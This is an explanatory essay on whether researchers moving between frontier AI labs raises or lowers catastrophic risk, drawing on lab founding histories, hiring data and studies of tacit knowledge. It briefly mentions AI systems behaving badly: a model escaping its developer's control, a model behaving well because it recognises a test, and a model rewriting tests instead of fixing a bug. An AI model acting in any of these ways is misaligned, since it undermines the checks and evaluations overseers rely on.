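# Does the spread of frontier AI researchers across labs raise or lower catastrophic risk?

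## What is at stake when researchers move between AI labs?

A few companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), train the most capable AI systems. The researchers who know how to build these systems often change employers. Some join a rival, some start their own companies, as the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic did, and some leave to check the labs' work from outside. People who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether this movement helps. It may spread the ability to build dangerous systems and intensify competition between labs. It may also bring safety habits and skills to labs that would otherwise lack them. A single hire can do both, so most of the disagreement is about which effect is larger, and when.

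### Frontier labs, catastrophic risk and racing

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. That level keeps rising, so a lab that doesn't improve its systems can stop being a frontier lab. Lawmakers need a more fixed definition, and *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

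Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI will cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or comparable harm, by accident or misuse. California law sets a far lower threshold, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. But the statute lists routes to harm that are familiar from the wider debate: a model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

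Racing means cutting precautions or speeding up work because a rival may get there first. The lead is how far the most capable developer is ahead of the next one. A longer lead reduces the pressure to race because it gives the developer more time for testing. A developer with a one-year lead can take three months to fix a fault and still be first, but one with a six-week lead would lose first place. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that every frontier company underinvests in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". This is one person's account, written to explain his own resignation, but he had worked on safety at one of the companies he was describing.

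### Three kinds of move

Google lost people in three different ways between June and September 2026.

In June, rivals hired two of Google's best-known researchers within the same week. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Shazeer's new job is to research methods of building models (Chang, 2026, *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*). Hires like these shift skill from one existing competitor to another without creating a new lab.

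In August, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals also left to found Discovery Loop, a spin-out, which is a company started by people who have left an existing one in the same field. Dean and Vinyals had both been technical co-leads of Gemini, and Dean had brought Vinyals to Google thirteen years earlier, according to *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026). In August the company had no staff or office. By December it had raised $1.2 billion to build AI that runs experiments, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026).

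Dean explains why this is now possible in a Chinese-language report by 刘 (2026), *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*. He says that only giants such as Google used to have the computing power for large-scale research, but a small team with enough money can now rent it. Google has invested in Discovery Loop and will supply it with cloud computing, so Dean still has ties to Google. It is unclear whether Discovery Loop will become a frontier lab. Its founders want to automate science rather than sell another chatbot, but they plan to start by using automated experiments to improve their own machine-learning algorithms.

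(A wrinkle in the California law matters for spin-outs. As enacted, it obliges only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to publish a safety framework, the document that ties a lab's precautions to the dangerous capabilities of its models. A new company with a billion dollars of funding and no sales could train a frontier model and owe the public only a shorter transparency report.)

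The third way to leave a lab is to join an independent evaluator, a government institute or a non-profit, which takes researchers' skills out of frontier competition instead of moving them within it. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind and Joe Benton left Anthropic, both for independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Benton went to METR, an organisation that assesses how dangerous AI companies' systems are. How much good researchers can do outside the labs depends heavily on what the labs let outsiders see. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026).

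### Tacit knowledge

Moves between labs matter largely because much of what skilled people know is hard to write down. This tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. Labs publish papers, and their staff could in principle write down a good deal more, but reading alone would not be enough for a rival to reach the frontier.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) began with "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. In his medical example, which is closer to research, a student can learn the symptoms of many diseases from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until she has learned to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi argued that a teacher's instructions leave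 a gap that the student has to close by her own effort, and that what she discovers in closing it is what the teacher could not tell her. He also allowed that careful study can make some of a skill explicit, so the tacit share of a craft can shrink.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in early 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and, later, staff at the North American laboratories that the technique had come from.

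Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people who already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Four of the twelve links through which the know-how passed involved someone spending an extended period at the other laboratory. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

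Secrecy explains part of this. Competing scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But openness would not have solved the problem, because the builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Meanwhile, another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

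It is unclear how far this carries over to AI. Collins said that he had picked a field that suited his argument, one that was new and experimental, and he did not rule out that somebody could build the laser from papers. Software, unlike electrodes, can also be copied exactly, which is a reason to expect less of AI know-how to be tacit. But trial and error is a much worse substitute for experience when each trial is very expensive. The trouble with the electrodes wasted perhaps £2,000 and six months, by Collins's estimate, while a failed training run for a frontier model can waste many millions of dollars.

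Training a large model means passing enormous amounts of data through a neural network, on thousands of chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts billions of numerical parameters. The outline of the recipe is public. Experienced staff add judgement:

- which data to keep, and in what mixture
- which results from small trial runs will still hold when the model is a hundred times larger
- whether a sudden jump in the model's error will pass, or is a reason to stop and go back to an earlier saved copy
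- which promising ideas the team has already tried and dropped

The last item is more a secret than tacit knowledge, because someone could write it down but the lab chooses not to publish it. A departing researcher takes both secrets and judgement with her. A contract can forbid her to share the secrets, but it can hardly stop her from using her judgement in her next job.

Tacit safety knowledge is the same kind of knowledge, applied to testing, training and monitoring AI systems so that they do less harm. Suppose a tester asks a model for help with a dangerous pathogen and gets a useless answer. She has to judge whether the model lacks the knowledge or her questions failed to draw it out. If the model behaves impeccably, she has to consider that it may have recognised the test. Her judgement is similar to Polanyi's bedside diagnosis, and a rival who reads her lab's published safety framework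 is roughly in the position of the student with the textbook. Some of the skill makes models more useful as well as safer, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that people prefer.

Skill is also different from a safety norm, which is an organisation's shared expectation about which precautions people take and when work stops. Norms are closer to what Collins described in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), where he called science "more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on pieces of information. A lab that lacks such norms may not give a researcher with excellent testing skills three weeks to use them.

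### From a move to a catastrophe

A move can change the chance of catastrophe through several channels, and they pull in different directions.

The most obvious is capability diffusion: more developers become able to build advanced systems, so more of them can have an accident or let a dangerous model fall into the wrong hands. Some invented numbers give a feel for the size of this. Suppose three labs each run a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With six such labs it is about 5.9%. To bring six labs back to 3%, each would have to cut its own chance to about 0.5%. So when the number of labs doubles, the average lab has to become about twice as safe just to keep the total where it was. (Independence is a strong assumption, since labs copy each other's methods and presumably each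 other's mistakes.)

Moves between labs also change how far ahead the leading lab is. A researcher who goes from the leading lab to the runner-up shortens the lead and may intensify racing, while a move in the other direction lengthens it. The effect of rivals' hiring on the race therefore depends on the direction of the move.

Precautions at the receiving lab may improve if the newcomer brings safety skills or norms and has enough standing to establish them. Precautions at the former lab may get worse because it loses that person's skills and influence. If the people most willing to object are the first to resign, they will no longer be in the meetings where managers decide about a release. A resignation may still do some good from outside. Benton, for example, hopes that independent checks will change the companies' incentives.

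Moves between labs also create personal ties. Former colleagues who now work for rivals can call each other about an alarming test result, and they may find it easier to trust a promise of joint restraint. Collins's study of physicists supports the idea that such ties help labs share what they know. Eleven of his twelve links rested on something beyond the laser itself, such as earlier exchanges or acquaintance, and in one case a scientist had been best man at a wedding. But those ties spread the ability to build the laser, so friendship between labs can spread capability as readily as caution. The most open British laboratory was so far ahead that it had the least to fear from the others, which suggests that sharing gets harder as leads shrink. Even if companies trusted each other, they would currently risk antitrust liability by agreeing to hold back together, as Benton points out.

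### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual effect of a move is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This difference is what matters for risk, and it can be much smaller than the move's apparent effect.

Suppose an engineer who has run large training jobs at one lab joins a rival, and with her help the rival trains a frontier model a year later. Suppose also that without her, the rival would have hired its second choice and reached the same point three months later. Her move then advanced the rival by only three months. If her old lab also needed three months to replace her, the move may have affected that lab more.

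The same test can give a different result for safety work. A lab that badly wants to train better models will find someone to do it, but a lab that never planned to hire a safety specialist may have no second choice. If it has none, a specialist who joins and insists on better testing is responsible for nearly all of the resulting improvement. Whether real labs behave this way is an empirical question, and the answer could easily vary from lab to lab.

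Staff at the labs reason this way about their own careers. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped because, if they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place". That will sometimes be true, but nearly everyone at every lab can use the same argument to justify staying, including people whose replacements would be just as careful.

The laser study includes a small example of this. A British laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the device, so complete Canadian secrecy about that version would have kept it from them for about half a year. The simpler version had apparently not occurred to either laboratory, so secrecy about it might have kept it from them for much longer.

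## Which labs were founded by people from other labs, and why?

Most Western frontier labs have founders who previously worked at Google or OpenAI. DeepMind is the exception, because there were no frontier labs for its founders to leave in 2010. Of the eleven later labs in the table, at least ten had a founder who had worked at OpenAI or Google (including DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014). Some of the newest labs may never train a frontier model.

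| Lab | Founded | Founders and where they came from | Aim they put first in public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind | 2010 | Three, from neuroscience, AI research and social enterprise | Scientific: "solve intelligence" |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Eleven, from Google, universities and technology companies | Safety: AI that benefits everyone |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Seven, all from OpenAI | Safety |
| Mistral | 2023 | Three, from DeepMind and Meta | Commercial: open models from a European company |
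| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and eleven others, many from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Scientific: understand the universe |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | 2024 | Three, two of them from OpenAI | Safety |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Two, from DeepMind | Commercial: coding agents, later open models |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Mira Murati and others, mostly from OpenAI | Commercial and scientific: AI that users can understand and adapt |
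| AMI Labs | 2025 | Yann LeCun and others, several from Meta | Scientific: models of the physical world |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | David Silver, from DeepMind | Scientific: AI that learns from its own experience |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Four, all from Google | Scientific: automated research |
| Epochal | 2026 | Three, all from xAI | Commercial and scientific: forecasting |

### Founding a lab for the sake of safety

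Worry about AI played a part in the first three foundings. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. By 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman were worried about DeepMind's new owner, Google. In an email to Musk that May, released years later in litigation between them, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. That December they and nine others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, with Ilya Sutskever, recruited from Google, in charge of research. OpenAI was meant to reduce the danger of a single leader by competing with it, so it began as both a safety project and an entrant in a race.

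Five years later, some of OpenAI's own staff left for similar reasons. Dario Amodei had overseen the work on GPT-3, then the most capable language model, and early in 2021 he and six former colleagues founded Anthropic. They argued that a safety-minded lab has to build the most capable models because researchers can't study the dangers of such models without having them. Amodei has since denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft drove them out. He says it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to take people you trust and carry out your own. His explanation leaves unclear which precautions, if any, OpenAI could have adopted to keep them.

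SSI went furthest in tying its business plan to safety. Sutskever announced it in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". He had also said that it might release nothing until it had found fundamentally better ways to make powerful AI safe and controllable, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. Investors were not put off. SSI raised $1 billion within four months, and less than a year after that it had a valuation of $32 billion without a public roadmap, as Rosenberg and Kotite, in *The Rise of the NeoLab*, recount. They think investors were paying for the people, the goal and the capital that would follow. (They are partners at Radical Ventures, which went on to co-lead the funding of Discovery Loop, so they have an interest in this way of valuing labs.)

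xAI is harder to classify. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and in the same month he incorporated xAI. Its official purpose was to understand the universe. Musk also offered this as a safety argument: an AI with enough curiosity would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

### Scientific and commercial aims

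After SSI, none of the labs in the table put safety first. (Many smaller labs are missing from it, and a founder who leads with science may still care about safety.)

Many of the recent founders came from Google DeepMind. Current and former staff interviewed for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) said the lab had reorganised itself around improving and selling Gemini, leaving less room for open-ended research. One former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Staff also mentioned low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and better offers elsewhere.

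By April 2025 DeepMind had also introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, so that competitors would not benefit from them. Tom Hurd, the founder of the data company Zeki, told Nolan that staff losses worsened at about the same time. Nobody has shown that the stricter rules caused the losses, but if they did, trying to slow capability diffusion through secrecy could lead a lab to lose the researchers who wrote the papers, along with knowledge that was never in them.

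LeCun left Meta over a scientific disagreement. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and AMI Labs is his attempt to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. His lab could take skilled people out of the main race for a while, or start a second race if he is right.

Jeff Dean had less to disagree with at Google. According to 刘, when someone asked him what he could do outside Google that he couldn't do inside it, he first mentioned focus, because everyone in a small company can work towards one goal. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Dean "wants to try something new". *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) gives his company's aim as bringing the benefits of science and technology to the world much faster, and does not mention safety. The investors it lists include LeCun and Geoffrey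 Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

Researchers have always wanted more freedom, but investors have only recently become willing to pay for it, which helps explain why there are so many new labs now. Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) reports that the investment firm Leonis Capital counted 119 "neolabs", research-led start-ups that put technical breakthroughs before products. They had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, though most had no revenue. Leonis argues that venture capitalists used to avoid this sort of research because it took many years to pay off, whereas a breakthrough in AI models can bring in customers within months. Without revenue to go by, investors value a neolab by who its founders are and who is willing to join them, so they are in effect bidding for people who have left large companies.

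Other counts are much lower. Rosenberg and Kotite put the total at more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years. Much of the gap is probably due to Leonis's broader definition, which includes robotics and AI for science, among other fields. The money is also very unevenly distributed. *The Virgin Unicorns*, a survey of twelve labs with no product, found that they had raised more than $29 billion, but $16.2 billion of that went to Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded in 2025.

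### Returns and second departures

Some founders have already gone back to established labs. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. Late that year, co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta. In January 2026, two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Within about a day, there were reports that at least two other researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI.

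Kahn and Goldman suggest that people left Thinking Machines for established labs because those labs could pay far more in cash, had shares that looked less risky, and had more computing power, while Thinking Machines had released only one product. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise", and suspected that OpenAI also saw a chance to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising. Safety isn't among the reasons given. SSI, which was founded to work on safety, lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta in the same hiring boom.

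Zoph then left OpenAI for a second time in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). The same article describes two other startups that lost people to large companies. Noam Shazeer left Google to co-found the chatbot company Character.ai, and Google paid more than $2 billion to get him and part of his team back, but he later left for OpenAI. Ashish Vaswani, who had worked with Shazeer at Google on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, co-founded Essential AI, and Nvidia hired the team behind it. A spin-out can therefore be a temporary stop between jobs at large companies, so counting foundings alone will overestimate how far researchers have spread.

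xAI lost all eleven of the people who had founded it with Musk. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba resigned within a day of each other in February 2026, by mid-March only Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen remained, and by the end of that month they had reportedly gone too, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The company carried on without them. SpaceX had bought it in February at a valuation of $250 billion, and it still had one of the largest AI training clusters in the world. In November, Kroiss and two other co-founders, Guodong Zhang and Zihang Dai, launched Epochal, whose software lets AI agents browse the web as it was in the past, as Constantin (2026), in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*, reports. Where there had been one company there were now two.

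Moves from American labs to Chinese ones are harder to count. Two prominent examples are from 2025, when Yonghui Wu left Google for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Shunyu Yao left OpenAI for Tencent. Nolan also reports that ByteDance is taking a growing share of AI hires in the Asia-Pacific region, but doesn't say where those people worked before. But Kahn and Goldman point out that Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI built competitive models without competing for the same people as the American labs.

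### Are researchers spreading out or concentrating?

The largest study of AI job moves, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that concentration rose and that the top firms changed often. It used about 535 million employment records to reconstruct moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It identified AI jobs by keywords in their titles and descriptions, then counted how often people left such a job at one firm for a position at another.

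The top tenth of hiring firms received 55.8% of these moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. In the rest of the labour market the figure stayed near 83%, so AI hiring became more concentrated but was still less concentrated than other hiring. Past success in hiring also helped firms slightly more in AI than elsewhere. On the study's estimates for the United States, a firm with twice as many past AI hires as another could expect about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with about 1.95 times outside AI.

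Yet the leading AI firms changed often. Li and colleagues gave each firm a score that rises when it attracts people from other high-scoring firms, and defined the top tenth as the core. In an average year, 72.6% of the American AI core kept its place, compared with 90.5% of the core in the network of non-AI jobs. Outside firms were also about three times as likely to enter the AI core as the non-AI core.

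These results are of little use for understanding frontier labs. The study covers every kind of AI job, and JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were all among the ten most central American firms in 2022. The American network had 2,255 firms, so a top tenth could include more than 200 of them, and researchers moving between firms in that group wouldn't change the group's share of hiring. The data also stop at the end of 2022, just as ChatGPT came out, and leave out moves between regions, such as from California to Beijing.

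Zeki's figures, which Nolan published in August 2026, are more relevant to the question. They cover 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. That fell to about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

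Growth inflates these ratios. A lab that loses 10% of its staff in a year hires three people for every one it loses if it grows by 20%, but sixteen if it grows by 150%. Zeki also estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%, compared with 27% at Google DeepMind. Combining the growth rates with the ratios suggests that Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting headcount in 2025 and OpenAI about 21%. This calculation is rough because the growth rates may not match 2025. Even after allowing for growth, Anthropic does seem to keep its staff better than OpenAI.

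An earlier report by the venture capital firm SignalFire similarly found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Part of that imbalance may be because Anthropic was younger and smaller, with fewer people to lose. To keep staff, OpenAI has paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees take ownership of their shares sooner, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

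Most people who leave a frontier lab do not seem to start or join a new one. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 60% went to three large rivals (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). The other 40% includes everyone who went to a university, another established company or a start-up.

The new labs are also small. Discovery Loop received thousands of applications in its first day and had 43 people by December 2026, according to Dean. If all 119 neolabs on Leonis's list were that size, they would employ about 5,100 people, roughly a quarter of the number Zeki tracks at ten companies. Some are certainly larger, but many of their staff never worked at a frontier lab.

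Most researchers still work at a few companies, and the main change is that Google's share has shrunk while OpenAI and Anthropic have grown. Experienced leaders have spread much further. In 2020 only a couple of Western organisations had people who had run the largest training projects, and now a dozen or more do. Which of these trends matters more for catastrophic risk depends on how many people it takes to reach the frontier. If a few dozen experts with rented computers can do it, the number of labs matters more. If it takes thousands, most of the new labs will fall behind or become part of a larger one.

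### What the founding history can prove about cause

People who built the leading models at one lab went on to run others. Founders who worried about safety also entered the race, and two of their labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, became leaders in it. It is harder to know whether there would be fewer frontier labs today if those founders had stayed where they were.

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) search the history of AI for "leverage nodes", small changes with large effects later on, and try not to assume that the present situation was inevitable. The founding of Anthropic looks like one. Seven people left OpenAI, and a few years later the industry had another leading lab. But OpenAI had already published its GPT-3 results in 2020, and any well-funded company could see that larger models worked better, so another company might have taken Anthropic's place a year or two later.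 DeepSeek's success suggests that a lab can get close to the frontier without many veterans of American labs, though DeepSeek might have got there sooner with them.

xAI might look like a natural experiment, since it lost its founders and kept its computers. In March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around", as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported, and he admitted that its coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. By then most of the founders had left. Their departure may have damaged the products, or they may have left because the products were failing. The merger with SpaceX happened at around the same time, which makes it harder still to separate the causes.

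If labs founded by people from famous labs do better than others, it is similarly hard to tell whether the cause is the founders' skill or the funding their reputations attracted. Investors give these founders billions because they expect them to succeed, and the founders spend the money on computing power and staff. A list of well-known spin-outs also leaves out those that failed before they became known.

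Stated reasons are also not fully reliable. Founders write their announcements for investors and recruits. Axios says top researchers consider, among other things, whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly, so a promise of safety helps with hiring whether or not the founder means it. Former employers also choose what to say. Constantin noticed that Pichai's memo on the day Discovery Loop launched named Dean and Ghemawat but left out Le and Vinyals.

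## How much capability does a departing researcher carry?

Researchers who leave a frontier lab can't legally take its code or models, so they spread capability mostly through what they know. That knowledge may help a new employer a great deal or very little, depending on what the employer already has and how soon it would have learned the same things another way.

### What a mover knows

Keeping a large training run going is a skill in itself. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3 that it had trained on 992 chips. *OPT* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When the model's error rose sharply, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model's parameters. Meta published the team's logbook, but most labs don't publish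 theirs, so this kind of experience usually stays with the people who had it.

If a lab rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each (invented numbers), it spends about $3.4 million during a week when nobody can work out why a training run keeps failing. An engineer who recognises the fault on the first day saves most of that money and time.

A researcher who changes labs also knows which ideas failed. Suppose ten ideas for improving a model look equally good on paper, only one works, and each takes two weeks to test. A lab that tests them one after another may need twenty weeks to find the one that works. If it hires a researcher who already knows, it needs only two weeks to check that she is right. But a lab with enough chips to test all ten at once also needs only two weeks, so she saves it only the computing power for nine experiments. Because computing power can replace some know-how, she saves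 the most time at a lab that is short of chips, which is also the lab least able to train a frontier model with what she tells it.

Newer models learn partly in training environments, which are tasks with an automatic check, such as a software project with a bug and a set of tests the repaired program must pass. If the check is sloppy, the model may learn to rewrite the tests instead of fixing the bug. A researcher who has seen that happen many times will write a better check. Labs publish little about their environments or how they select and mix their data, so a departing researcher can probably teach a rival lab more about these than about methods that papers cover well.

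A departing researcher can most easily pass on which research direction the old lab thinks is worth a large investment, because it takes no special skill to convey and fits in a memo.

### The memo that Geoffrey Irving took to DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving was a research lead on safety at OpenAI before he joined DeepMind in October 2019. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that he soon circulated a memo at DeepMind that he had brought with him. It made the case for scaling up language models and for the "pure language hypothesis", roughly the idea that training on language alone could produce general intelligence.

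So a safety researcher brought a rival lab an argument about capability. Safety and capability were hard to separate at OpenAI. Hao writes that Dario Amodei, who was overseeing safety work there, wanted stronger language models so that people could discuss values with them and give them feedback. Anyone who did safety research there would have learned why OpenAI expected scale to work.

It is much less clear that the memo changed what DeepMind did. In Hao's account, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020, eight months after Irving arrived. Any head start the memo gave DeepMind lasted about three months, because in January 2020 OpenAI researchers published the main evidence, their "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve smoothly with more parameters, data and computing power.

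The memo may have had a delayed effect, since people who had already read the case for scaling could have acted on it more quickly when GPT-3 appeared. Irving also co-authored DeepMind's December 2021 paper on its own large model, Gopher. But DeepMind had other language-model researchers, and GPT-3 would have got their attention without him.

A new hire can argue for training a giant model, but somebody who controls the budget has to commit the money. At Google, Jeff Dean urged researchers to pool their computing power and train one, and researchers at Meta pressed their managers for similar resources. Hao writes that neither company's leaders committed themselves until after ChatGPT. The essay *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* emphasises how big a risk OpenAI had taken, because the attempt was expensive and in 2019 it was far from clear that better prediction of internet text would lead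 to such capable models.

### What the new employer must already have

Samsung had no background in DRAM, the working memory of computers, when it decided to make it in 1983. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, describe how it caught up. NEC, Toshiba, Texas Instruments and Intel all refused to license their designs. Micron, which was in financial trouble, agreed, but was very reluctant to reveal know-how that Samsung could use later. So Samsung opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and hired Korean engineers from IBM, Intel and other American firms. (Korean companies paid some of these engineers three or four times as much as their own chief executives.)

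American and Japanese competitors predicted that Samsung could not produce a 64K chip within three years. With the laboratory's help, Samsung learned the design and the production process in six months. Ten months later, the laboratory had its own design for the next chip, reportedly better than the one Micron had licensed.

The engineers don't deserve credit for the whole two and a half years, because Samsung also had Micron's design and full technical support from equipment makers, who gave it because Samsung was the first chipmaker to adopt their newest machines. By 1987 Samsung was spending 12.6% of its sales on research and employed 966 researchers. The three-year forecast also came from competitors, who may have underestimated a newcomer. Even with these advantages, Samsung was not the first in the world to develop a new generation of memory chip until 1994, when it developed the 256M.

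Song and colleagues used patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on, to measure what individual engineers brought with them. They identified 28 engineers who had patented at American firms and later in Korea or Taiwan. After the move, these engineers filed 82 patents containing 572 citations, 8.39% of them to the engineer's former employer. The researchers then paired each cited patent with an uncited one from the same technology class and about the same date. Only 3.49% of the uncited patents belonged to the former employer, so the engineers drew on their old firm's work about 2.4 times as often as otherwise expected. Knowledge clearly moved with the engineers, but an engineer who cites the work she knows best hasn't necessarily taught it to her new colleagues, and more than nine in ten citations were to work from outside the engineers' former employers.

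In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), the same researchers studied engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. The hiring firms learned more if they were less tied to their own past research, if the engineer's expertise was far from theirs, and if she worked outside their core technology. If AI labs are similar, a latecomer or a spin-out will learn more from a former OpenAI engineer than Google will, because Google has already built its own version of most of what she knows.

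(Korea's own companies later had to worry about the same thing. When Hyundai tried to hire two of Samsung's key engineers, Samsung's chairman asked the country's president to step in, and both engineers went back. Some junior engineers still moved to Hyundai and LG and took Samsung's most advanced technology with them. Few companies have a stronger weapon than that, and a non-compete clause is certainly a weaker one.)

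Spin-outs seem to inherit know-how as well. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) studied makers of computer disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Spin-outs had more know-how and were more likely to survive if their parent firm was more capable when the founders left. Some of this may be selection, since strong firms hire strong people, who might have done well wherever they had trained. Firms that were good both at technology and at getting new products to market early also produced fewer spin-outs than firms that were good at only one. Google before ChatGPT looks like a firm that was good only at technology, since its researchers had invented the transformer but it was slow to turn language models into products. Arthur Mensch told the news site Sifted that he had left DeepMind to co-found Mistral because DeepMind was "not innovative enough".

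Mistral released its first language model within three months. Its founders' experience with such models at DeepMind and Meta helped it move that fast, as did the €105 million they had raised. But the model had only 7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 three years earlier, and was far from the frontier. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, set out to replicate GPT-3 from published information, and in 2022 released a model about a ninth of the size. Its members had the skill to build a working language model, but they depended on donated computing power.

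### How much of the skill survives the move

Research on Wall Street suggests that a star analyst's performance depends partly on the firm. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed more than 1,000 highly ranked stock analysts at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. When a star changed banks, performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

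A later analysis, *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), shows that performance fell most among stars who went to weaker firms or went alone. Those who moved to a stronger firm, or brought colleagues along, did about as well as before. Much of what had looked like individual talent had depended on the bank's resources and the star's colleagues.

A researcher who leaves Google loses access to its chips, its internal software and the colleagues who know how to fix both. But AI researchers often move in groups, as the founders of Anthropic and Discovery Loop did. If Groysberg's results apply to AI, a group like this carries more capability than the same people would if they left one by one for different labs. Spin-outs would then spread capability more effectively than ordinary hires, at least when they can raise enough money.

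Groysberg measured the analysts' own performance, but a researcher's value to a lab depends on her effect on the whole lab's performance. A researcher whose own output drops by a fifth may still have raised everyone else's, because she only has to explain a useful method once. A stock analyst has less to share, since last year's insight into a company is of little use to a colleague who covers another industry.

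The best attempt to measure what the hiring firm gains is Wang, Feng and Sun's *AI Spillover is Different* (2025). They used about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and identified about 1.2 million AI workers by keywords in job titles and descriptions. For each of 3,502 listed American companies, they calculated the AI intensity of the firms it had hired AI staff from in the previous five years. They then tested whether companies that hired from more AI-intensive firms had higher sales, given the same labour, capital and materials.

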